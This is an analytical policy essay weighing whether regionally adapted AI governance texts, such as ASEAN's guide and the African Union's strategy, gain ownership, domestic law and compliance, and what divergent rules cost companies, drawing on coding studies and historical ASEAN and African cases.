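The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2024), a companion study from the same Cambridge project, covers the UN, the OECD, the WTO and NATO. It lists agriculture, education, cybersecurity, environmental monitoring and healthcare as the most promising areas for cooperation. The project's list for the regional forums puts climate and education first, followed by cybersecurity, agriculture and health. Optimistically, the overlap could mean that the whole world wants to work on the same things, but it could also mean that a method giving nearly the same answer for NATO and the African Union is too coarse to pick up the differences that matter.

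Theme coding is more useful for comparing emphasis. The African Union mentioned digital transformation 66 times and ASEAN 27 times, a gap far larger than the difference in the number of documents. Youth development ranks among the 15 most frequent themes only for the African Union, and trade only for APEC. Such counts can be an early sign of which subjects a region is likely to regulate, but not of whether its rules will be compatible with anyone else's.

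### Requirements in eleven rulebooks

To measure how far regional rules diverge, researchers have to read the rules themselves. Fritz and Giardini oversee Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based initiative that tracks digital regulation around the world. In 2024 its researchers coded what they considered the 11 most advanced AI rulebooks, from seven jurisdictions. They used one taxonomy throughout, so a duty received the same label whatever the local law called it, and linked each requirement to the OECD principle it serves.

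The study found 74 different requirements, which appeared 744 times across the 11 rulebooks. Only three of the 74 appeared in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. Over a third appeared in only one or two jurisdictions. The requirements covered ten policy areas, and more than half of the 744 appearances concerned either design and testing standards or regulatory compliance and transparency.

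The finding that only three of the 74 requirements appear in all seven jurisdictions is weaker evidence of divergence than it looks, because a requirement is less likely to be present everywhere as the number of jurisdictions grows. If each government had adopted each requirement independently with a probability of 63%, a fairly high rate of agreement, about three requirements would be expected to appear in all seven (0.63⁷ ≈ 0.04, and 4% of 74 is about three). With 19 jurisdictions and the same rate, the expected number would be practically zero.

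The figure for the rare requirements is stronger evidence. Under the same assumption, only about 7% of the requirements would appear in just one or two jurisdictions, whereas Digital Policy Alert found over a third. The pattern seems to be a few duties that nearly every jurisdiction imposes and many local ones. Two of the three universal requirements, data protection and non-discrimination, belong to fields where many countries had laws long before they regulated AI. Part of the agreement may therefore come from those older laws and be weak evidence of how well governments are coordinating on AI now.

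The total of 744 also needs care because the coders must have counted some requirements several times within a single rulebook. The total averages ten uses per requirement across 11 rulebooks. That average would be impossible if each rulebook counted at most once per requirement, since over a third of the requirements appear in only one or two jurisdictions. A long law that repeats itself will therefore count for more than a short one that imposes the same duties.

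This makes it risky to read the counts as priorities. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, compared how much weight the rulebooks give to each principle. By this measure, China and the United States emphasised the principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values more than other governments did. China probably scores high because rules on personal data and discrimination are filed under this principle and China has many of them, not because its government is unusually devoted to democratic values.

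The taxonomy affects the result. If the coders had divided the same rules into 30 broad requirements, more of them would have been universal, and with 200 narrow ones hardly any would have been. An earlier Digital Policy Alert (2024) listing includes a comparison of G20 members' data rules on 45 fixed dimensions. Fixing the dimensions in advance makes it easier to distinguish a country with a different rule from one with no rule, although the researcher still has to choose the dimensions.

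A topic's absence from an AI law is also ambiguous, because other laws may cover it. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* emphasizes that AI rules are part of a wider body of law, policy and cultural expectation, which complicates comparisons between regimes. For example, a country may leave discrimination out of its AI law because its employment law already forbids it. Someone who codes only the AI law will record a gap even though companies there have a legal duty not to discriminate. Requirement counts therefore probably overstate divergence between countries with well-developed general laws. Adding the relevant general laws to the texts before counting would correct this.

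A count of rulebooks also goes out of date quickly, so any figure from spring 2024 covers only the rules and drafts that existed then. Gasser's examples of flagship national efforts included a Canadian bill and a US executive order on AI. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, and President Trump revoked the order two weeks later.

### Domestic rules against international texts

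Neither design directly shows whether national rules implement the shared texts. That requires comparing the two, as Digital Policy Alert did in a more recent report. It covers nine international frameworks and 84 laws and regulations from 19 jurisdictions, with 935 requirements.

The rise from 744 to 935 does not mean that regulation grew by a quarter, because the two totals are not comparable. In 2024 there were about 68 uses of a requirement per rulebook, while the newer total of 935 across 84 texts averages about 11 per text. Either the two reports count different things or the newer one includes many short, narrow laws.

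Comparing a country's laws with international texts produces two lists. The first contains international commitments that the country has not written into its law, which may mean that it has not kept a promise or that it imposes the duty in some other way. The second contains domestic duties that no international text mentions. Optimists see these duties as local additions that leave the norm's core intact, while pessimists see them as requirements that a foreign company has to discover for itself because they are not in the OECD Principles.

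Registration and filing duties are clear examples of this second kind. The EU's AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. In China, providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion must file their algorithms with the internet regulator. The OECD Principles and the Hiroshima code contain no such requirement, probably because a voluntary international text has no regulator to register with. Many domestic duties without an international counterpart are likely to be procedural in this way, and would count as added duties or different means on the five-grade scale.

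The comparison shows that rules are similar, but not that one influenced another. Under the Hiroshima code, developers should help users recognise AI-generated content, and China also requires labels on such content. A coder comparing the two texts would record that the Chinese rule has an international counterpart. But China is not in the G7, and its rules on labelling synthetic content took effect in January 2023, nine months before the G7 leaders endorsed the code. To credit an international text with a domestic rule, a researcher has to show that the rule came later and that its drafters used the text.

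Vague international wording also makes matches too easy. A framework clause on managing risks throughout a system's life can be matched with almost any domestic safety duty. The more frameworks a researcher includes, the greater the chance that some phrase will fit. With nine frameworks, a finding that a domestic duty has no counterpart is therefore fairly reliable, but a match should be checked against the clause it rests on.

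### Why the studies do not contradict each other

Theme coding favors the optimists because almost any two governments worried about AI will discuss jobs, skills and growth, while requirement coding favors the pessimists because almost any two legislatures will write their duties differently. The Cambridge researchers also studied different bodies from Digital Policy Alert. They looked at APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20, which mostly issue declarations, strategies and guides, whereas Digital Policy Alert coded the rulebooks of jurisdictions that can impose duties on companies.

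China and the United States are among the governments that appear in both studies. As members of APEC and the G20, both endorsed documents on the ten shared themes, and both are among the seven jurisdictions whose requirements diverge widely. Agreeing on themes and then writing different rules at home is what one would expect from localization, but it is also what critics of fragmentation complain about, so the two results together do not show which interpretation is right.

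A fairer test would apply both methods to the same texts. ASEAN's guide and the EU's AI Act would make a good pair, but a coder would first have to decide whether a voluntary guide contains any requirements. If recommendations count, the two texts will probably share many items, including risk assessment and human oversight. If only binding duties count, the overlap is zero. Reporting both figures would be better than choosing one, because the zero reflects current law and the higher figure suggests how much work the two regions would save if ASEAN's members later turned the guide into law.

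### Thresholds, conflicts and enforcement

Even a careful count of requirements can give the same score to rules that work very differently. Data breach rules are an older example. The EU's data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. The main US health privacy rules allow up to 60 days, and companies can report breaches that affect fewer than 500 people once a year. A coder would enter "breach notification" for both and record full agreement, leaving out the deadlines and size limits that determine how many reports a regulator receives and how soon.

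Differences of this kind may be harmless to a company. A company that follows the stricter rule and reports every breach within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Similarly, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If another country required a year, a company could satisfy both laws by keeping its logs for a year. If another country required deletion after 30 days, the company could not obey both laws for the same logs. An overlap score would count both the one-year and the 30-day rules as mismatches with the AI Act, though only the 30-day rule is incompatible with it.

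None of the counts above shows how many of the unmatched requirements conflict. This is the most serious gap in the evidence on fragmentation, since conflicting duties are the worst harm the pessimists predict. Most of the unmatched requirements probably do not conflict. Those found in only one or two jurisdictions can all be extra duties that are a nuisance to companies but possible to meet. Anyone comparing a regional version with another rulebook can fill this gap by adding a column where a lawyer notes, for each pair of differing duties, whether one company could meet both, and how. This takes perhaps a few days for two rulebooks of 20 and 15 requirements, but it becomes a large project for 19 jurisdictions, which may be why researchers prefer to count requirements.

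Comparing legal texts can also overstate agreement. The AI Act applies directly in all 27 EU countries, so a comparison of its duties across them would find close to 100% agreement. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills in the EU since 2021 and finds that more than half of them apply the Act. Schrepel argues that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do. Under identical wording, a company may face an active regulator in one member state and an understaffed one in a neighbouring state. Counting the national laws that apply the Act as 27 separate sets of rules would also be misleading, because it would make one regulation look like many countries independently adopting similar rules.

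The taxonomy in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) also covers enforcement mechanisms, whether rules apply across the economy or to single sectors, and whether they intervene before or after harm occurs. These features are harder to add up than requirements, because there is no clear way to weigh a shortage of inspectors against a missing duty, so they are best reported alongside the overlap figure rather than included in it. They also describe enforcement only on paper, such as the fines a regulator may impose. Measuring the share of companies that carry out their duties requires inspection records, published reports and complaints.

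## Checking whether regional versions win support and compliance

Counting shared requirements shows what regional texts contain, but the case for regional versions depends on what governments and companies do afterwards, along the four links from ownership to legitimacy, domestic law and compliance. Signatures are weak evidence for any of these links. Governments sign some texts because the texts require little of them, so a soft regional version may attract more signatures than a strict global one even if nobody feels ownership of it.

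Scholars had noticed that states comply with most of their treaties, usually without any threat of sanctions. In response, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties requiring roughly what they would have done anyway. They proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise do. High compliance with a shallow agreement shows very little. A voluntary AI guide is an extreme case, since no government can violate it.

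Each link therefore needs evidence that would look different if the regional text had never existed.

| Link | Evidence that would support it | Evidence easily mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting produces ownership | Regional officials changed the text against outsiders' wishes and still defend the changes | A foreword about regional values |
| Ownership produces legitimacy | Judges, campaigners or former opponents rely on the text | Speeches by the people who drafted it |
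| Legitimacy produces domestic law | A later statute whose drafters used the regional text | A national strategy that already existed |
| Domestic law produces compliance | Officials or companies reverse decisions or withdraw systems because of the law | Training courses and workshops |

### Two security proposals in Southeast Asia

Acharya's two ASEAN cases date from the 1990s, so there is a long later record to check. In the first, the Soviet Union, Canada and Australia proposed a security institution for the Asia-Pacific. They modeled it on a European conference whose members, including Cold War rivals, shared military information and let observers attend large exercises. ASEAN's governments feared it would threaten three of their practices: avoiding military cooperation, officially seeking to limit the role of outside powers in the region, and preferring informal understandings to binding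 rules.

ASEAN-ISIS, a network of think tanks from five member countries, worked with Western scholars on a version the governments could accept. They kept the ideas that the institution should include every major power and that deterrence was a poor basis for security. They cut the legalistic measures and the European link between security and domestic politics. The ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994, with China, Russia and the United States among its members. ASEAN ran the meetings, gave up its goal of limiting outside powers and kept its rule against interfering in members' internal affairs.

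This is good evidence of ownership. It is also fair evidence of wider legitimacy, because China and the United States both disliked the original idea but accepted ASEAN's rewritten version. Acharya cites American reluctance as evidence against the obvious rival explanation, that small states take up the norms powerful states prefer. If that were right, we would expect ASEAN to have rejected the proposal.

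The forum's later conduct is less impressive. Its 1995 concept paper set out three stages: building confidence, preventive diplomacy (keeping disputes from turning into conflicts) and resolving conflicts. Emmers and Tan (2009), in *The ASEAN Regional Forum and Preventive Diplomacy*, concluded that the forum was still at the first stage after 15 years. *Asean Regional Forum at a crossroads*, an opinion piece in The Edge Markets, made the same complaint 25 years after the forum was founded, and added that nobody had asked its chair to mediate in any dispute.

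The think tanks had removed the binding measures to get governments on board, but Emmers and Tan think this does not fully explain the forum's limited progress on preventive diplomacy. Other talks in the region involved governments that were just as divided and protective of their sovereignty, yet still managed some preventive diplomacy. Their examples are the six-party talks on North Korea and the ASEAN-China talks that produced a 2002 declaration on conduct in the South China Sea. In their view, ASEAN's informal way of working was useful until the forum turned it into a rigid procedure. Lowy Institute's *ASEAN regional forum less might be more* is kinder, and credits the forum with bringing together countries as hostile to one another as India and Pakistan. Whether the forum complied with its own norm depends on whether that norm was a promise to talk or to act.

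The second case is the failed attempt to loosen the rule against interference. In 1998, after a financial crisis spread across the region, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed that ASEAN members should be able to comment openly on one another's internal affairs when these affected their neighbours. He called this "flexible engagement". The idea drew partly on the Western doctrine of humanitarian intervention, but Surin left out any mention of coercion. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia still led the opposition, and Surin dropped the term that July. ASEAN did set up an informal process for monitoring members' economies and a small group of ministers for political crises, but told the ministers to stay out of members' internal affairs.

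Acharya attributes the different outcomes to four factors. Non-interference was still popular, but many members had already lost faith in excluding outside powers. A network promoted cooperative security, while two politicians, whom their peers saw as agents of the West, backed flexible engagement. ASEAN could attach cooperative security to principles it already had, and only cooperative security promised the organisation more prestige. All four are plausible, but the two cases differ on every one, so comparing them cannot show which mattered most.

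In 2005, ASEAN's members joined the UN consensus on a related norm, the Responsibility to Protect. Caballero-Anthony, in *The Responsibility to Protect in Southeast Asia*, describes strong caution in the region, if not hostility, towards the norm's provision for military force as a last resort. Capie (2012), in *The Responsibility to Protect Norm in Southeast Asia*, disputes claims that the region had localized the norm, arguing that localization requires active borrowing. Maulana and Newman (2022), in *Contesting the 'Responsibility to Protect' in Southeast Asia*, examined the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the killings in the Philippine "war on drugs". They found that governments in the region resisted international scrutiny, and that officials argued ASEAN already had its own principles and frameworks for dealing with abuses.

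So the governments had adopted the text and then resisted its use. The officials' argument also shows that a region can cite its own framework as a reason not to apply the global one, a risk missing from the optimists' reasoning.

Resistance can weaken over time. In October 2021, 23 years after Surin's colleagues rejected a much milder step, ASEAN excluded the head of Myanmar's military government from its summit because he had not carried out a peace plan agreed with the other members.

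### A refugee treaty that widened the global definition

The Organisation of African Unity, the African Union's predecessor, adopted its own refugee convention in 1969. The global treaty, the 1951 Refugee Convention, protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion. The African treaty repeats that definition and adds people who have to flee because of external aggression, occupation, foreign domination or "events seriously disturbing public order". For example, a farmer who flees a civil war in which nobody has singled her out is a refugee under the African treaty, but may not be one under the global treaty. Under its own terms, the African treaty is the "effective regional complement in Africa" of the 1951 Convention. On the five-grade scale, the wider definition counts as an added duty.

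The treaty came into force in 1974, and more than 40 African states are now parties. Many put the wider definition into national law, including South Africa in 1998 and Kenya in 2006. In 1984, a meeting of Latin American officials and jurists adopted the Cartagena Declaration, which cited the African precedent and recommended a similar definition. A number of Latin American countries later wrote that definition into their laws. Regional versions seldom influence rules elsewhere in this way.

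Conduct has been more mixed. In *The End of Asylum?* (1999), the refugee scholar Bonaventure Rutinwa described how African governments largely admitted refugees until the late 1980s and then became more restrictive. Tanzania, a party to the convention throughout, closed its border with Burundi in 1995. In late 1996 it ordered hundreds of thousands of Rwandans to go home, and its soldiers helped move them. Since policies changed so much under the same treaty, the treaty was probably not the main cause of the earlier generosity. African states had also hosted people fleeing colonial wars before 1969, so the treaty partly codified existing practice, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have suspected.

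Refugee law has sometimes restrained a government. In 2016, Kenya announced that it would close Dadaab, a huge complex of camps housing mostly Somali refugees. Kenya's human rights commission and a legal aid organisation, which had played no part in writing the 1969 African treaty, went to court. In February 2017 the High Court blocked the closure because it would violate the constitution and Kenya's international obligations to refugees, and the government had to change its plans. All four links seem to be present here, though the constitution and the 1951 Convention might well have led to the same ruling without the African treaty.

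### A declaration that qualified universal rights

In the 1993 Vienna Declaration, UN members agreed that national and regional particularities "must be borne in mind" and, in the same sentence, that states have a duty to protect all human rights regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems. Article 7 of the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration of November 2012 calls human rights universal and keeps the appeal to regional and national context, but leaves out the states' duty. Other articles balance rights against duties and allow governments to limit rights on grounds such as public morality.

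Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked ASEAN's leaders to postpone the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration, and dozens of civil society groups denounced it after its adoption. They worried that any government could use the regional context as an excuse. The declaration also has defenders. When ASEAN's leaders adopted it, they promised in a statement to implement it in line with the Universal Declaration and the Vienna Declaration. It includes some rights that the Universal Declaration does not mention, such as the right to safe drinking water.

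The ASEAN declaration is not binding, and ASEAN's human rights commission cannot rule on complaints from individuals. The mass expulsion of the Rohingya and the Philippine killings both came within five years of the declaration's adoption, and the official responses that Maulana and Newman describe made the same appeal to regional principles that had worried the critics. The governments would probably have resisted scrutiny without the declaration, so it would be unfair to blame it for their responses, but it did nothing obvious to stop them.

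The refugee treaty and the declaration suggest a simple check of whether a regional AI text adds to the global rule or qualifies it. The refugee treaty states the global rule in full and then adds to it, so a court can apply either definition, while Article 7 of the declaration qualifies every right on its list at once. "People may contest automated decisions, and in our region they may also ask for an explanation in their own language" follows the refugee treaty. "People may contest automated decisions, subject to national circumstances" follows Article 7.

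### Signs of implementation in 135 countries

Regional AI texts are too recent for this kind of history. The broadest evidence on national practice comes from *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. Researchers in each country looked for government frameworks (laws, strategies or guidelines) in 17 policy areas, such as children's rights, public procurement and safety. Where they found one, they looked for a government activity that put it into practice.

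They found such activity in 55% of cases worldwide, including 66% in the Global North and 45% in the Global South. The overall numbers also show that adoption proves little. Of the 135 governments, 128 had made some form of commitment to responsible AI, but the average score was about 35 out of 100.

One matching activity, most often a training course or workshop, was enough to count toward the 66% and 45%. The figures therefore don't measure how thoroughly a government has carried out its policy, or whether companies comply, which Adams and colleagues did not assess. Of the 104 countries with at least one active framework, 70 had run training of this kind, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. If the test had been an oversight body, both groups of countries would have scored much lower.

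The age of the frameworks may be one of several causes of the gap between the two groups, because governments need time to act on a new policy. Between the first and second editions of the index, the average number of areas a country covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. Assuming that countries kept their earlier frameworks, about 45% of the South's coverage was less than two years old when data collection ended, compared with 26% of the North's.

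A rough calculation shows that age alone cannot explain the gap. Suppose that governments everywhere are half as likely to have acted on a newer framework as on an older one. To match the North's 66%, the rate for older frameworks would have to be about 76%. The same rates would give the South about 59%, so age would explain seven of the 21 points. Even if no government had acted on any of the newer frameworks, the South's figure would be 49%, still above the 45% that the researchers found.

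Shortages of money and staff may also explain weak implementation. In a foreword to the index, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme attributes developing countries' low implementation scores to infrastructure, financing, technical expertise and bargaining power. In a second foreword, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, rejects the usual explanation, lack of capacity. He argues that frameworks in the Global South stay non-binding because governments there depend on foreign technology they cannot yet replace. He points to Peru, which has written one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South, as a sign that legal skill is not lacking. Training officials would help much more if Opp is right than if Dhar is.

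Legal force may also play a part. In the Global South, 78% of the frameworks counted were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North, and a ministry can set aside a guideline more easily than a statute. Some of the gap may also reflect visibility. The researchers relied on publicly available evidence, so a ministry that publishes little online will look inactive. The groups are also broader than their names suggest, because the index uses a UN classification of developing economies that places Singapore and Saudi Arabia in the Global South.

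None of this tests regional adaptation directly. Adams and colleagues counted international texts only where they were binding at national level, so ASEAN's guide and the African Union's strategy did not count toward any country's score. That rule is sensible, but it means the index does not compare countries that have a regional text to draw on with similar countries that do not. The gap between North and South is evidence that the fourth link is weak in many places, but it does not show whether regional versions make it stronger or weaker.

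### ASEAN's guide in four countries

Smerchuar (2026), in *Emerging Ethical AI Governance in Southeast Asia through Global and Regional Frameworks*, examined how ASEAN's principles appear in the policies of Singapore, Viet Nam, Indonesia and Thailand. Using policy documents from 2019 to 2026, she rated each country on seven principles. Singapore was strong and Viet Nam moderate on all seven. Indonesia and Thailand were moderate on transparency, fairness and privacy, but only "emerging" on accountability, human oversight, safety and robustness. She concluded that the four countries share the principles but differ widely in putting them into practice.

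Some of the differences look like localization. Indonesia ties AI ethics to Pancasila, its official state philosophy, and Viet Nam emphasises data sovereignty. Oversight and accountability may be weaker areas because they need somebody with the authority to intervene, whereas a ministry can endorse transparency with a written statement.

The study does not show that ASEAN's guide caused any of this. The guide came out in February 2024. Singapore had published the second edition of its governance framework in 2020, and the guide follows that framework closely, so in this case the country influenced the region. Indonesia, Viet Nam and Thailand had all adopted national AI strategies by 2022, so the shared principles in those documents could not have come from the guide. They may have come from the OECD and UNESCO texts, from Singapore or from one another.

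The index allows a partial check on Smerchuar's readiness ratings in the table. The two scores, out of 100, come from Adams and colleagues. The first covers a government's AI frameworks and activities, and the second covers general conditions such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and consumer protection.

| Country | Readiness to implement | AI policy score | General conditions score |
|---|---|---|---|
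| Singapore | High | 36.8 | 76.1 |
| Viet Nam | Medium | 34.6 | 56.7 |
| Indonesia | Low to medium | 31.5 | 58.5 |
| Thailand | Low to medium | 29.6 | 57.6 |

The order is the same, but the AI policy scores are close together. Singapore leads Viet Nam by only two points on AI policy but by 19 on general conditions. This suggests that the four countries differ mostly in the strength of their institutions, which a regional guide cannot supply. Binding rules score higher on the index, so it probably underrates Singapore, which has relied heavily on voluntary frameworks.

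Viet Nam is the clearest candidate for the third link. Its National Assembly passed a law on AI in December 2025, after the index's data collection had ended. The law sorts systems by risk, but both the ASEAN guide and the EU's AI Act do the same, so the resemblance does not show which of them the drafters used. Drafting papers or interviews with the officials involved could settle this, and Smerchuar suggests interviews as the next step for research.

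In a 2025 exercise that went beyond what global principles had spelled out, Singapore also had AI systems tested in ten Asia-Pacific languages with participants from nine countries. The testers found that safeguards were weaker in regional languages than in English. Developers elsewhere can act on this finding, which came from paying attention to regional needs. But the exercise was part of Singapore's own programme, so it is stronger evidence for regional work on AI safety than for the guide.

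### The African Union's strategy

The evidence of ownership is better for the African Union's strategy. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that dozens of experts from across the continent contributed to it. The strategy groups risks into four kinds instead of copying the EU's levels of risk: environmental risks, risks from the systems themselves (such as bias), structural risks (such as unemployment) and risks to African values. The environmental category reflects the continent's experience of pollution from mining and oil. The strategy also draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that emphasises people's dependence on one another.

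There is less evidence about the next stages. By July 2025, a year after the African Union released its strategy, Okolo and Raji counted 13 African countries with national AI strategies or draft policies, fewer than a quarter of the union's 55 members. Some of the 13 had acted before the continental strategy, including Mauritius in 2018, Egypt in 2021 and Rwanda in 2023. Kenya's March 2025 strategy came eight months after the African Union's and makes cultural preservation a guiding principle. This is consistent with some influence from the continental strategy, but Kenya could easily have chosen the principle on its own.

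Binding rules are rarer still. Nigeria and Kenya had AI bills before their legislatures, but Kenya's bill and Nigeria's main one date from 2023, before the strategy. According to the index, binding frameworks covered about 5% of the policy areas in the 39 African countries assessed, and non-binding ones another 16%. No African country required its government to disclose the algorithms it uses.

The African Union's earlier convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, did not get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force until 2023. In the meantime, many African countries passed their own data protection laws. Countries can therefore legislate fairly quickly even when a regional treaty is slow, so counting national AI laws in a few years' time will not by itself show that the continental strategy worked.

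### Capacity-building in place of enforcement

Turobov, Coyle and Harding propose addressing weak enforcement by building capacity instead of imposing sanctions. Their argument has a respected precedent in *On Compliance* (1993), where Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly break treaties because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the means to comply or change takes time, and less often because they intend to cheat. If so, there is no point in punishing a government, but training its officials makes sense.

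By this reasoning, a regulator that cannot test an AI hiring system cannot enforce a rule against biased hiring, however strict the rule. A regional programme that trains the regulator's staff and shares testing tools helps them find faults, and companies fix the faults because they expect to be found out. Peers in other countries notice who is falling behind and offer help. None of this requires threats, so a government that would have refused a binding treaty may join.

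The first step is plausible, but the rest needs evidence from outcomes, which the Cambridge study's documents cannot provide. The index shows that governments are training people. In Africa, 54% of the countries assessed had some government activity on AI literacy, but none had any on public procurement of AI or on disclosing government algorithms. If training led to enforcement, we would expect some of the countries that started early to have moved on to audits and oversight. Nobody seems to have checked this, and two years of data may be too little to show it.

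Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection also applies here. Help may be enough where the rule requires something the government already wants, such as more AI engineers or better tools for detecting fraud. It is less likely to be enough where compliance goes against the government's interests. A ministry that knows how to publish a list of its systems may still not want to disclose a faulty welfare algorithm, because that would be embarrassing. In the index, only 18% of governments had a framework requiring them to disclose their own systems. Rich countries were among those without one, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

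A fair test of capacity-building would compare regulators who received regional training with similar regulators who did not, before and after the programme. It would count inspections, systems altered and complaints resolved in the complainant's favour. A regional body running such a programme could collect these figures cheaply if it started before the training.

### How much of each link the evidence supports

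The best-supported part of the argument is that governments feel ownership of norms they have adapted. ASEAN's governments defended a security forum they had reshaped, and African states have kept their wider refugee definition for more than half a century. The African Union's AI strategy shows signs of real adaptation. ASEAN's AI guide is a more doubtful case because so much of it resembles one member's framework.

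Evidence for the second link comes almost entirely from the older cases, chiefly China and the United States changing their positions on the regional forum and Kenya's courts using refugee law. No comparable example has turned up for a regional AI text, such as a judge or a former opponent relying on the ASEAN guide. Searching court records and parliamentary debates for such references would take little effort.

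The third link, that regional versions produce domestic law, has good support in refugee law, where national statutes reproduce the African definition of a refugee almost word for word. In AI, the link is plausible but unproven. National policies are multiplying, but many came before the regional texts and the rest have other possible sources.

The evidence for regional versions is weakest on compliance. African states have both honoured and broken their refugee treaty, and the ASEAN Regional Forum has stayed at its first stage. Nobody has yet measured compliance with regional AI texts. This does not mean the texts have failed, since ASEAN's guide is less than three years old, and 48 years passed between the African refugee treaty and the ruling on Dadaab. Someone judging a regional AI text today should give it little credit for compliance and ask its sponsors what they are recording now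 that would show a change later.

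## Estimating what divergent rules cost

The argument against regional versions is that divergence costs more than local support is worth. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, written for CEIMIA, a Canadian centre that supports international work on AI. They describe companies that cannot tell which rules apply to them, duplicate audits, contradictory duties, and firms that seek out lenient regulators. They do not estimate these costs for AI, and they call for economic studies that would.

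The costs arise in four ways:

- A company duplicates work when two authorities want the same thing in different forms, such as two bias tests of one hiring system.
- Duties conflict when obeying one law means breaking another.
- Activity moves when companies launch products, or do their riskiest work, wherever the rules are loosest.
- Regulators lose learning when they cannot compare results, because a fault found in one country then tells officials in the next one very little.

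A published estimate of what divergent rules cost should count only costs that would disappear if every region adopted the same rule, however strict. Any cost that would remain is a cost of regulating AI, which is a fair subject for debate but not an argument against regional versions of the rules.

### Duplicated work

Most of the available figures fail this check. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues against a "patchwork" of state laws by citing a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its AI law. But the projected loss comes from what Colorado requires, and it would not shrink if the other 49 states required the same. He also counts more than 1,100 AI-related bills introduced in the states in 2025, although most bills never become law.

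The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that a package of changes to EU digital law, covering data and cybersecurity as well as AI, could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Commission was promoting the package at the time. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* gives a narrower figure of €225 million a year from simpler AI documentation for small and mid-sized firms. Both figures estimate what firms would save if one region asked for less, so they give a rough idea of what paperwork costs under a single rulebook. A second region that required its own version of the same documents would add some cost for every firm that sells there.

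Faveri and colleagues quote a 2023 APEC finding that effective digital trade rules raise digital trade by 11% to 44% in successive years. Their earlier op-ed, *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (2025), presented this as the annual boost that interoperable frameworks could give to cross-border AI services. But APEC's figure covers digitally ordered and delivered trade in general, so it is not an estimate for AI.

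Duplication can also occur within a single region. The European AI Forum, which speaks for start-ups, complained in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) of duplicate documentation and inconsistent enforcement inside the EU. Lawmakers have since allowed the Commission to lift particular AI Act duties for products where older safety law already protects people equally well.

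### A firm with three rulebooks

In this invented example, a firm sells applicant-ranking software in regions A, B and C, and earns €2 million a year in A.

| Duty (invented) | Region A | Region B | Region C | What the firm does | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for sex bias | Every year | Every year | Every two years | Runs one yearly test and writes it up three ways | €70,000 |
| Administration | Register the system (€4,000) | Appoint a local representative (€30,000) | Translate the instructions (€10,000) | All three | €44,000 |
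| Applicants' ethnicity | Record it for every job in A, so that auditors can check for bias | Never record it for residents of B | No rule | Cannot comply when a resident of B applies for a job in A | Lost sales |

The bias tests overlap. One test costs €60,000 and each extra write-up €5,000. If every authority insisted on its own test, the firm would pay an average of €150,000 a year, because C requires a test only every second year. If the authorities accepted one another's results, the firm would save €80,000 a year. The administrative duties accumulate, but the firm can meet them all.

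The ethnicity rules conflict. The firm can limit the conflict by using different settings in each region, because most people apply for jobs in their own region. But both laws cover a resident of B who applies for a job in A, and no form or legal opinion will let the firm comply with both. If these cases make up 2% of applications in A and the firm turns them away, it might lose only €40,000 a year, less than it spends on paperwork. It could lose far more if employers in A refuse to buy software that rejects foreign applicants. Either way, the firm cannot solve the problem by spending more on compliance, so it has to give up some business, break a law or wait for a legislator to change one.

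The EU has dealt with a similar conflict in its own law. Its data protection rules generally forbid companies to process data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive matters, but a company may need such data to find out whether its system discriminates. The AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use the data for this purpose under strict safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends the permission to companies that use such systems and to other kinds of AI. The EU could fix the conflict because one legislature had power over both rules, but no legislature has that power when the rules of two regions conflict.

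Actual conflicts between rules are harder to find than warnings about them. Faveri and colleagues suggest that a healthcare algorithm following strict EU data rules may violate US state laws that permit broader collection of biometric data. But those laws permit broader collection without requiring it, so a company that collects less data complies with both.

### Data rules as the nearest measured parallel

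Economists have studied divergence more closely for rules on sending data abroad. OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) uses a 2022 survey, completed by 85 firms in 32 economies, on what data rules cost companies and whether safeguards won them customers. It also uses trade statistics to estimate how far exports fall as an economy's digital trade rules become more restrictive. It then combines both results in a model of the world economy to simulate changes in the rules.

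| Scenario | Change in world exports | Change in world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Rival geopolitical blocs restrict data sent to each other | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| Every economy restricts data sent to every other | −8.45% | −4.53% |
| No economy regulates data flows | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| Every economy adopts moderate safeguards | +3.60% | +1.77% |

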